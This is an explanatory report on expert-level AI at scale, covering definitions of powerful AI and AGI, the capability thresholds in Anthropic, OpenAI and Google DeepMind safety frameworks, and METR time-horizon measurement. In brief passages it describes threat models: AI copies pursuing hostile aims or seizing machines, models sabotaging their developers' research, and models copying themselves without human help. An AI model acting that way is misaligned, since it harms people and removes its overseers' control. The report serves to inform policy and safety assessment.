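# Expert-Level AI at Scale: Assessing Capability Thresholds for Science, Cyber Operations and Military Power

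## What expert-level AI at scale means

Expert-level AI is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that matches skilled human professionals on most cognitive tasks in most fields. Cognitive tasks are, roughly, those a person could do at a computer, such as writing software, planning an experiment, reviewing a contract or reading satellite images. Because the system is software, whoever holds the trained model and enough computer chips can run many copies at once, each on its own task. With enough chips and electricity, the owner could add the equivalent of a million engineers without the decades a government would need to educate them.

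Governments, research institutes and AI companies are trying to work out what changes when there are very many copies of an expert-level AI. They focus mostly on scientific research, offensive cyber operations (attacks on other people's computers and networks) and military power. They disagree about how close the technology is. Some people think human-level AI already exists, while others think it is decades away. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) observe in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, a report for the European arm of the research organisation RAND, that it is hard to tell where this disagreement comes from without a shared definition.

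### Amodei's "powerful AI"

One definition, from Dario Amodei, covers the number of copies of an AI system as well as their skill. Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 essay, repeats the six-part definition of "powerful AI" that he first gave in 2024.

- The system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, among them biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch.
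- It has every interface that a person working remotely has: text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet. It can order materials, direct experiments and give people instructions as well as take them, all with more skill than the most capable humans.
- It takes on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and finishes them as a smart employee would, coming back with questions where necessary.
- It has no body, but it can operate existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, and in theory could design new ones.
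- The chips that trained it can afterwards run millions of copies, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, except where the physical world or slow software holds it up.
- The copies can work on unrelated tasks or join forces as human colleagues do, perhaps with some groups specially trained for particular jobs.

Amodei calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He imagines that a country of 50 million people appears somewhere in the world in about 2027. Each of them is more capable than any Nobel laureate, statesman or technologist, and thinks ten times as fast as everyone else. He asks what the national security adviser of a major state should worry about in that situation.

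Amodei gives five answers. The country might have hostile aims and pursue them through weapons, cyber operations, influence or manufacturing. If it simply follows orders, terrorists might use some of its people as mercenaries. A dictator or a rogue company might have built it to dominate everyone else. Even if the country is peaceful, its productivity might cause mass unemployment or radically concentrate wealth. Rapid technological change might also destabilise societies in unplanned ways. He thinks a competent official would probably call the situation "the single most serious national security threat we've faced in a century".

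Much of that verdict is built into the premises. The adviser in the story already knows that the 50 million exist, how good they are and how fast they work, whereas a real adviser would first have to find out. The stated speed also varies, with 10 to 100 times human speed in the definition, "hundreds of times" in the run-up to the thought experiment, and ten times in the thought experiment itself. Amodei concedes that the analogy is imperfect, since the motives of AI systems could range from complete obedience to something quite alien. He also addresses the objection that minds without bodies can't conquer anyone. He replies that they could take control of existing machines such as self-driving cars, speed up the development of robots, or pay people to act for them.

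It may be more useful to ask about a smaller, more specialised AI population. In testimony titled *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, RAND vice president Mitre (2025) asked a US Senate subcommittee what the government would do if an AI company announced a model equal to one million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 percent of human programmers. That is a fiftieth of Amodei's population, all in one profession, but Mitre still thought it could significantly disrupt the balance between attack and defence in cyberspace. An analyst who waits for all six of Amodei's properties could miss a change that needs only some of them.

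### Quality, autonomy and quantity

Amodei's definition combines three things that are easier to judge separately. Quality is how well a system does a task compared with skilled people. Autonomy is how much work it can complete without help. Quantity is how much of that work gets done at once, which depends on the number of copies and the speed of each.

Expert-level AI at scale means quality, autonomy and quantity combined in one system. A drug company could have all three in separate systems and still have no artificial chemists. Its chemistry model answers questions better than anyone on the staff, but each answer uses a roomful of chips, and a chemist has to decide every next step. Its stockroom program reorders solvents for months without supervision, but only at about the level of a careful trainee. Its sorting program runs in a hundred thousand copies, but they can only mark abstracts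 of scientific papers as relevant or irrelevant.

Real systems have been similarly uneven. In 2025, as Negele and colleagues recount, Anthropic's model Claude could sometimes automate hours of work that would challenge a junior software engineer, yet it could not reliably run a small vending-machine business. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro excelled at hard mathematics examinations but failed in peculiar ways at selling T-shirts online. Researchers call this pattern a "jagged frontier". Models do well where data are clean and plentiful, as in coding and formal mathematics, and often struggle where a job requires experience or common sense, or where nobody has stated the problem clearly. Those models are now old, and newer ones may not fail in the same ways. Amodei expects the unevenness to matter less because he thinks models are advancing fairly uniformly on every dimension. That is a forecast,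 but an analyst assessing a particular system can test it for gaps.

The value of running many copies also depends on their autonomy, meaning how long each can work between human checks. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a person must spend five minutes checking each copy after every hour of its work. One supervisor can then oversee twelve copies, and a million copies need about 83,000 supervisors. If each copy needs checking only once every forty hours, about 2,100 supervisors are enough. Making the copies faster doesn't increase the output per supervisor, because a copy that works at ten times human speed does an hour's work in six minutes and then needs a five-minute check, so a supervisor can barely keep up with one.

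### Other definitions

Most writing on AI and security uses the term artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Mitre uses it to mean human-level or superhuman-level intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. Negele and colleagues use it for systems that match or exceed humans at most economically useful cognitive work. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a volume of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) published by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, contributors chose their own definitions. The editors report that most of these definitions included performance at or above human level, a general scope and a degree of autonomy.

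None of these definitions specifies a number of copies, a speed or a price. A single machine that filled a building and did the work of one very versatile professional would qualify as AGI but would change little. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, uses a definition that requires more autonomy. *AGI*, its overview of definitions, uses the term for AI that can take over nearly all non-physical work and do it as well as an expert, including complicated projects that last months.

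The milestones that people associate with AGI also differ in breadth. Negele and colleagues sort them into four groups: matching humans at AI research, at the non-physical parts of science in general, at all cognitive work, and at all work including physical work. They place Amodei's powerful AI in the science group. They also suggest that an AI scientist of Nobel quality may be easier to build than a system that can reliably automate most mundane office work, since science may offer an easier training environment and many office tasks rely on knowledge that nobody has written down. If so, AI could transform a research field while accounts departments still needed their staff, and an analyst who treated office automation as the warning sign would notice the change late.

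Forecasters use the most exact definition because they need questions that can eventually be settled. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 about the following milestone. A commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. The comparison is with professionals in 2025, so the standard does not rise if AI later makes people better at their jobs.

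The cost ceiling is the part of this milestone most closely related to the number of copies, but the connection is weak. At five times the human cost, 50 million copies would cost as much as 250 million professionals, so a system could pass and still be far too expensive to run as a country of geniuses. The requirement to cover every occupation can instead make the test too strict. A system could surpass everyone alive in biology, mathematics and software and still fail because it fell short in one other profession.

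| Definition | Quality | Autonomy | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI (Amodei) | Above a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | Tasks of hours, days or weeks | Millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed |
| AGI (Mitre) | Human level or above across a wide variety of cognitive tasks | No requirement | No requirement |
| AGI (METR) | Expert level on the vast majority of non-physical work | Projects of several months | No requirement |
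| Milestone of the Forecasting Research Institute | Above the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | Whatever the tasks demand | No number, but a cost of at most five times human labour |

Predicted dates differ partly because definitions differ. The median expert on the institute's panel saw an 80 percent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and gave 2050 as the likely year if they did. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, said 2047. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away. His definition doesn't require AI to cover every occupation, which brings the date forward. But it requires more skill than the panel's does, so he and the panel must also disagree about the pace of progress.

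### Thresholds, compute and time horizons

A capability threshold is a level of ability or real-world effect at which the people who set it judge that the risk changes and call for new precautions. The threshold might be that a model can break into a well-defended network without human help, which is an ability, or that a field of research moves twice as fast as before, which is an effect. METR lists definitions of AGI based on effects, such as $100 billion in profits or 10 percent growth in the world economy. Effects are hard to dispute, but they can be measured only after the change has happened.

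AGI makes a poor threshold because precautions can't be tied to a point that nobody can identify. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, call the point at which companies reach it "unknown, potentially unknowable". More precise thresholds can also prove misguided. Anthropic voluntarily ties its safeguards to what its models can do, and Amodei says of that experience that lines that look important in advance can "turn out to be silly in retrospect".

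AI models need computing power, or compute, at two stages. Developers use training compute to make a model by adjusting its internal parameters on enormous amounts of data. They use inference compute to run the finished model, and every copy needs some. A frontier training run uses so many chips that the same chips can later run a very large number of copies, which is why Amodei ties the number of copies to the resources used in training. A developer that finishes training a better model therefore already has much of the hardware needed to run it in bulk, whereas an air force that designs a better fighter still has to build the aircraft one by one.

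Inference compute can pay for more copies or for longer thinking by each copy. Negele and colleagues suggest that a problem such as curing a disease could justify more than €1 million of compute at a time, although the models of late 2025 typically struggled to make good use of more than a few euros' worth. If later models can make good use of €1 million, their owners could spend €100 million on a hundred efforts at that price or on twenty million at €5 each. An estimate of how many copies a developer can run therefore means little without the amount of compute each copy uses.

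METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. To estimate it, evaluators time skilled people on tasks of many lengths and then give the model the same tasks. Amodei credits Anthropic's Opus 4.5 with a time horizon of about four hours, which refers to the time a human would need. The model itself may take far less.

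Succeeding half the time is also a low standard for unsupervised work. If a project consists of five such tasks in a row, each with an independent chance of success and no opportunity to fix mistakes, the model completes it about 3 percent of the time. With an 80 percent chance on each task, it completes the project 33 percent of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about the 80 percent standard, and before the survey closed, METR published a result close to what the panel expected for the end of 2026. This is some reason to suspect that the panel's later dates are also too late.

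### From ability to consequence

To connect a model's test score to a shift in the balance of power between states, an analyst has to show that the tested ability produces a large volume of work, that the work has an effect in some field, and that the effect changes what states can do to each other. Mitre's million programmers are a convenient example.

Suppose a model can write and break software as well as the top 1 percent of programmers. To get a million programmers' worth of work from it, its owner also needs enough chips to run that many copies and the money to run them. The model must also be autonomous enough that the copies don't all have to wait for a supervisor.

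Something else may then hold up the work. Finding flaws in an enemy's software is of little use to an attacker if the defenders, perhaps using the same model, fix them first. In weapons development the obstacle is often physical, and Mitre points out that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is not the same as building one. Early trials of AI agents in offices had mixed results, and Negele and colleagues attribute some of the disappointing ones to companies' disorganised data. Even in AI research, where most of the work is digital, experts disagree about what measured research ability implies for the actual pace of progress. METR (2025) helped to run a pilot survey of eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters because of this disagreement.

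An effect in one field may also fail to increase a country's power. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that building AGI would not automatically give the United States or China dominance. The state would have to apply it to specific valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, which might sometimes prove unworkable. Mitre draws a similar lesson from military history, in which adopting a technology has mattered more than inventing it. Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) adds that the benefits arrive over years and that accidents and misuse reduce them, so a country that comes second but manages the risks better could end up ahead. Amodei himself expects many of the social consequences to come a few years after the technology. Still, AI copies that can plan, manage and write software could do part of the work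 of adoption, so the slow spread of earlier technologies may be a poor guide to how long this one takes.

AI can have strategic consequences even if none of the earlier links holds. Karl Mueller, a contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI. A government that expects a disarming strike may attack first, even if no AI system could make such a strike possible.

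## Writing a threshold that can be tested

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve AI developers whose published policies contain capability thresholds. The wording of a threshold can determine when a company must tighten its security, delay a release or stop training. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all written thresholds for AI systems that do AI research, but the wording differs so much that a system could meet one company's threshold and fall well short of another's.

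### What the drafter has to choose

A government worried about AI in battery research could set a threshold for an ability, such as designing a working battery without human help, or for an effect, such as batteries improving twice as fast as before. Evaluators can test the ability before the effect appears, but they then have to guess how the model will affect the field.

The government also has to decide whether it cares about replacing researchers or about speeding up research, because either can happen without the other. A model that runs all the simulations might double a laboratory's output while the laboratory still needs all its chemists. If the laboratory has only ten machines for testing batteries and they already run day and night, even a model that could replace every chemist might not speed up the research.

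"Twice as fast" also needs a point of comparison. A fixed baseline year keeps the standard from rising as people get used to working with AI. But after a few years, hardly anyone in the laboratory will remember how long the work took without it. An absolute standard, such as a battery that stores a stated amount of energy per kilogram, avoids this problem, but people may reach it for reasons unrelated to AI.

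Finally, the threshold can depend on what has already happened or on what the developer expects. Waiting for facts is risky if the precautions take longer to build than the next model takes to train. Acting on expectations leaves more time to prepare, but whether the threshold is met then depends on a forecast that outsiders can't easily check, made by a company that may lose money if the forecast is high.

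### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, contains four thresholds. The one closest to expert-level AI at scale is "automated R&D in key domains". It applies to systems that could do all the work of large, first-rate research teams, or dramatically speed it up, in fields where rapid progress might threaten international security or upset the balance of power. Anthropic's examples are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself.

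Anthropic doesn't justify each example separately, but their link to power is fairly clear. Better weapons change what an army can do. Robots would let a state turn the plans of its AI copies into physical work. Factories and data centres need energy. Better AI could speed up progress in all the other fields.

For now, Anthropic evaluates only AI research. It reasons that this field probably suits the current strengths of AI systems and is easier to assess than the others, and that faster AI research could by itself bring on the other dangers very quickly. AI developers also have unusually good evidence about AI research because they can observe their own, whereas they have no comparable view of a missile laboratory. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows the company to use its own progress as evidence because it doesn't expect anyone else to try much harder than it does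 to speed up AI research. However, a model with unusual strengths in materials science could transform weapons research while adding little to AI research, and Anthropic's evaluations for this threshold might miss it.

Models can cross the threshold by two routes, the staff route and the pace route. On the staff route, Anthropic has to conclude that its models could fully replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. If those staff cost a hypothetical $1 billion a year, the models replacing them could cost up to $5 billion. Anthropic doesn't have to actually replace anyone, so it has to infer whether its models could do so from tests and from the work its staff still do. A model that could do everything except decide which ideas were worth pursuing would not meet the standard.

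On the pace route, Anthropic has to observe or expect AI capabilities improving at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automated research, rather than extra staff or chips, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and that the trend would lead to still faster progress if it continued. This route therefore requires a large speedup but only fairly modest proof that AI caused it.

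Doubling the rate of AI progress squares the yearly growth factor rather than doubling it, because successive gains multiply. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which developers use three times as much training compute and better algorithms make each unit of it three times as productive. Effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, then grows ninefold. At double the rate, developers make two years' progress in one, and effective compute grows 81-fold. More generally, suppose that effective compute normally grows by a factor of *g* each year. If the pace multiplier (how many times faster a field advances than it did before AI contributed much to it) is *m*, the yearly growth factor becomes *g* to the power of *m*.

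Most of that extra growth might have to come from algorithms. If chip supply limits training compute to tripling each year, algorithms have to provide the remaining factor of 27, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress. An AI system that helped only with algorithms would therefore have to triple the pace of algorithmic progress to double the pace of overall progress.

Doubling researchers' productivity with AI is also not enough. This productivity gain is called labour uplift, which is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match their output with it. Researchers need chips for their experiments as well as time, so a labour uplift of two may produce a much smaller gain in overall progress. Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, mentioned compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, which could have meant either doubled progress or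 doubled productivity. In April, Anthropic (2026) explained on its policy updates page that it meant doubled progress.

In July the company changed the wording again to settle a harder case. Suppose chips become scarce, so that effective compute would grow only threefold a year without AI, but AI systems doing research keep it growing at its previous ninefold rate. AI has then doubled the pace of progress, because ninefold growth in one year equals two years of threefold growth. Under version 3.4 this doesn't meet the threshold. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up their own development, and it thinks a steady trend may well continue. That is reasonable, but AI would already be responsible for half the progress, and the pace could jump if chips became plentiful again. The company concedes that the threshold "has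 proven difficult to operationalize".

### One system, three sets of rules

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research, which OpenAI defines by two indicators. The leading indicator is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is an improvement as large as the one between its models o1 and o3, made in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, at a pace the company can sustain for several months. This is a pace multiplier of five, which would turn Anthropic's illustrative baseline of ninefold growth a year into growth of about 59,000-fold.

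OpenAI's required response also changes abruptly between the two levels. At High it must meet a stricter security standard, while at Critical it must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI was still using these levels in November 2026, when it released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the company's safety documentation, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), this was the first model it had released to the public at High for self-improvement.

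The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's framework also has two levels. A model reaches the acceleration level when people have used it to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than historical rates. It reaches the automation level when it can do all the work of "any team of researchers at Google focused on improving AI capabilities" at roughly comparable total cost. The company recommends stronger protection against theft at the automation level, because a thief with enough computing power could use such a model to build far more capable ones.

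To compare the definitions, suppose all three companies have the same system. Its early version writes all the code and runs all the experiments, but people in every team still decide what to try. Progress at each company is 1.6 times as fast as in 2024, its fastest year without much help from AI, and the company expects the multiplier to reach 1.8 next year. With the ninefold baseline, a multiplier of 1.6 means growth of about 34-fold a year. A later version could replace every researcher at three times the cost of employing them. But by then each company has no spare chips for more experiments, so the actual and expected multipliers stay at 1.6 and 1.8.

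| Threshold | Early version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, staff route | No, because people still choose the research | Yes, because the cost is below the limit of five times |
| Anthropic, pace route | No, because 1.8 is less than 2 | No |
| OpenAI, High | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, Critical | No | Unclear: research is fully automated, but the agent may not be superhuman and the pace is far below 5 |
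| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Probably, if 60 percent faster is "substantially" faster | Probably |
| Google DeepMind, automation | No | Doubtful, because three times the cost is hardly comparable |

The early version triggers extra security at OpenAI and probably at Google DeepMind, but it doesn't cross Anthropic's research threshold. The later version does, although research is moving no faster than before. Small changes could alter these results. If Anthropic expected a pace of 2.1 next year instead of 1.8, the early version could cross the threshold by the pace route with no change to the model. If the early version could run a single team at Google unaided and at an ordinary cost, the verdict would depend on whether "any team" means every team or at least one.

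When a company announces that it has or hasn't automated AI research, an analyst needs to know which definition it used, because the definitions correspond to different dangers. A system that can replace the whole staff creates a risk if someone steals it or it sabotages its developers' work, even if a shortage of chips is holding back progress. Faster progress leaves governments and safety researchers less time to respond, even if thousands of people are still doing the research.

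### Why Anthropic abandoned fixed safety levels

Anthropic's original policy, published in September 2023, was organised around AI Safety Levels, sets of required safeguards that became stricter as models became more capable. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

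In February 2026 Anthropic stopped listing safeguards for future models. It now describes what a developer should be able to argue convincingly at each threshold, for example that neither thieves nor the developer's own employees could use a model to cause a catastrophe. It presents these standards as recommendations for the whole industry and lists its own plans separately. Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons in its announcement of version 3.0.

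Anthropic's tests had not produced clear answers. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The company took the precautions anyway, but its uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking other companies and governments to do the same.

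Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and some of the later safeguards looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites a RAND security standard for stopping top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking organisations, which RAND described as "currently not possible". The company could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

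Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, giving his own views in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expected some people to be upset about the move away from "hard commitments". He replied that the company had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. But he admitted that it had been easy to think Anthropic was binding itself.

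The objection carries weight even if nobody broke a promise. An outsider can check a list of safeguards against what a company has done, but someone has to judge whether an argument is strong enough. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what counts as good risk assessment, and suggests that third parties should eventually decide. Until they do, its chief executive and responsible scaling officer normally make the decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it when the case relies heavily on comparisons with other developers' risks.

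The promise to pause is also much narrower now. For models that cross the research threshold, Anthropic commits to delaying as needed only if it has a clear lead, or if all its serious competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. The commitment does not cover a close race against at least one careless rival. Anthropic argues that pausing alone in such a race would let the least careful developers set the pace. It says it would still strongly consider a pause in other circumstances, but outsiders could not hold it to that statement of intent.

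### Signs of a bad threshold

Some thresholds use words that nobody can measure. OpenAI requires the risks it tracks most closely to be measurable, meaning that tests exist which closely follow the potential for harm. An essay from May 2026, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, disputes that the Critical level meets this requirement, because OpenAI has not defined a generational improvement, explained how to tell when two improvements are equivalent, or specified how many months count as "several". The criticism is fair, since the step from o1 to o3 is only an example and does not provide a unit of measurement. Google DeepMind's "substantially" has the same weakness. Anthropic does give a number, but it still has to choose how to combine many abilities into one rate of progress. A drafter can test the wording by giving two analysts the same evidence and seeing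 whether they independently reach the same verdict.

Other thresholds take effect too late. The same essay estimates that about three years' worth of progress would accumulate before OpenAI's lagging indicator applied. At five times the normal pace, that much progress would take about seven months, while three months would produce fifteen months' worth. The leading indicator could apply sooner, but OpenAI hasn't explained what would make a research agent superhuman. The essay proposes halting development when a model's METR time horizon passes two months, as assessed by an independent body. This threshold would be clearer and might apply earlier. But evaluators would need many tasks that take skilled people months to complete, and a model that succeeded at half of them still might not speed up research very much.

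Google DeepMind tries to solve the timing problem with "alert thresholds", set low enough to show that a model may reach the real threshold before the next full assessment. The company can move an alert threshold if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the real threshold. That makes sense when the original alert threshold was too cautious, but it also lets the company control when its own alert triggers. An analysis titled *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the framework more generally for relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

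Rewriting a threshold as a developer's models approach it is also a bad sign. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two thresholds for AI research, which covered automating entry-level research work. However, this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence, and the assessment was more subjective than the company liked. Two weeks later, it published the rewritten policy. The current version has no entry-level threshold for research, and its staff route requires models that could replace all staff. Anthropic kept a separate threshold for AI systems in a position to commit serious sabotage, which covers part of the same danger, and it acknowledges that earlier research thresholds might be sensible.

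OpenAI changed course in similar circumstances. In August 2026, after finding preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model might be Critical for cybersecurity, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" its framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) described this as a rewrite. The old threshold had still been of some use. Partly because of the same evidence, OpenAI paused one stage of training for two weeks on models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold.

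Developers learn as their models improve, so a change in a threshold's wording is not proof of bad faith. An analyst can apply the old and new wording to the same model and see whether the result changes. If it does, the developer should be able to explain why the old threshold was wrong. Anthropic gave such an explanation in October 2024, when it stopped treating models' ability to survive and copy themselves without human help as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards. It said that this ability, at the level it had first considered, didn't justify those safeguards, and it kept the old threshold as a trigger for further tests.

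## Judging whether a system works at expert level

Several of these thresholds, including Anthropic's staff route, depend on comparing AI systems with people. METR's time horizons, published since 2025, provide such a comparison for software work.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures the length of a task. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete each task as quickly as they can. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and generally get the same instructions and tools as the model. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If three people finish in two, four and eight hours and a fourth fails, the length is four hours (the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8).

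The model attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results. Evaluators then fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's original version as follows:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂(*t*)

Here *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the time the task takes a human. A more capable model has a higher α, and a larger β means the chance of success falls more steeply as tasks get longer. At the 50 percent horizon, *p* is one half and the left side is zero, so log₂(*t*) equals α/β.

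Suppose a model has an α of 2.08 and a β of 0.69, with time in hours. These invented values make the arithmetic easy because each doubling of task length halves the odds of success.

| Time a skilled human needs | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | 80% |
| 4 hours | 67% |
| 8 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% |
| 32 hours | 20% |

This model has a 50 percent horizon of eight hours and an 80 percent horizon of two hours. If the curve held for very short tasks, its 99 percent horizon would be about five minutes. METR doesn't publish 99 percent horizons, because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

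A model with a 50 percent chance of success at a given task length may still consistently succeed or fail on many individual tasks of that length. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a 50 percent time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, METR found that it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The human comparison is also weaker than it sounds because METR's professionals have never seen the project before. They resemble new hires or freelancers more than the people who normally do the work, and someone who knew the code well might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner. A task also counts as long only if it is one connected piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each solve one.

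### The margin of error

METR had limited data on how long people took to complete its earlier set of 228 tasks. Nguyen and Fithian report that people typically made about four attempts at each task, and that METR used an expert's estimate for the 29 percent of tasks with no valid human timings. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results with these uncertainties included. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent, and a consistent error as large as the usual difference between people could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

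An analyst can therefore trust the trend more than any single horizon. This makes it hard to apply a threshold set at a fixed horizon, such as the proposal to halt development when a model reaches two months. With an error factor of 2.3, a model measured at two months could have a true horizon of less than one month or more than four and a half.

ErnestScribbler also notes that if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, those tasks would look shorter than they should, which could bias the trend. The public data aren't enough to check whether this happened.

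The same proportional increase in horizon can also be harder to achieve at some task lengths than at others. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes, but outside that range difficulty rose fairly steadily with length. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nobody yet knows whether there is a similar range among tasks that take weeks, where longer tasks are hardly more difficult.

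### METR's November 2026 update

By early 2026, METR's tasks were almost too easy to measure the best models. Only 31 of the 228 took people eight hours or longer (METR, 2026). In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The next month, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not establish an upper limit to what the model could do.

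On 20 November 2026, METR published results from a harder set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now have 50 percent horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing about tenfold a year. If that continued, the best public models would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by November 2027.

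The two horizons alone would give a slower doubling time of about 4.2 months, but they come from different sets of tasks, so they are a poor basis for a trend.

Kinniment and colleagues also compared models with skilled people. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, where the aim is to make a program do something faster or better, models usually matched or beat the people tested. Models are also improving at tasks that are hard to score, though from a lower level.

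The new set includes some of these less tidy tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers graded. In another, models rated philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that models rated the arguments less well than humans did and that METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. An evaluation would presumably have to be useful to clear the bar, so an analyst should probably conclude that models are improving rapidly but have not yet clearly reached an acceptable standard.

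Longer tasks will solve the measurement problem only temporarily. Four human attempts at a 27-hour task take 108 hours of skilled work, and four attempts at a 270-hour task would take 1,080 hours, or about half a working year. Longer tasks are also harder to score fairly with a program. METR already relies partly on other evidence. It judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above an earlier model based mainly on one machine-learning task and on Anthropic's answers in a questionnaire and an interview (METR, 2026).

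### Exams, puzzles and guessing

Other tests measure abilities that a time horizon misses. Humanity's Last Exam consists of very difficult questions with definite answers across many academic disciplines. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in early 2025, the best model scored 8 percent on the full set. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 percent using tools. Probably no human could match that, because nobody is a specialist in so many subjects. But professionals rarely receive a finished question with one correct answer. A hospital doctor has to decide what to ask the patient, and an engineer has to notice when the bridge a client requests is wrong for its purpose.

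ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out an unfamiliar environment. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, humans could solve every environment and frontier models scored below 1 percent. Eight months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, the first perfect score by any model. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard setup, so whether it ranks above or below Astra depends on which Astra result an analyst uses.

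Astra's score in the standard setup allows a fairer comparison with other models, while its score in the adapted setup is closer to what a determined owner could get from it. The higher score usually matters more for a security assessment, since a military laboratory would adapt its software too. The 30-point difference also shows why testing a model in only one way isn't enough to conclude that it can't do something.

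Neither test measures how a model responds when it doesn't have the answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, asks factual questions and calculates, among those a model didn't answer correctly, the share where it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. In autumn 2026 this share was 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

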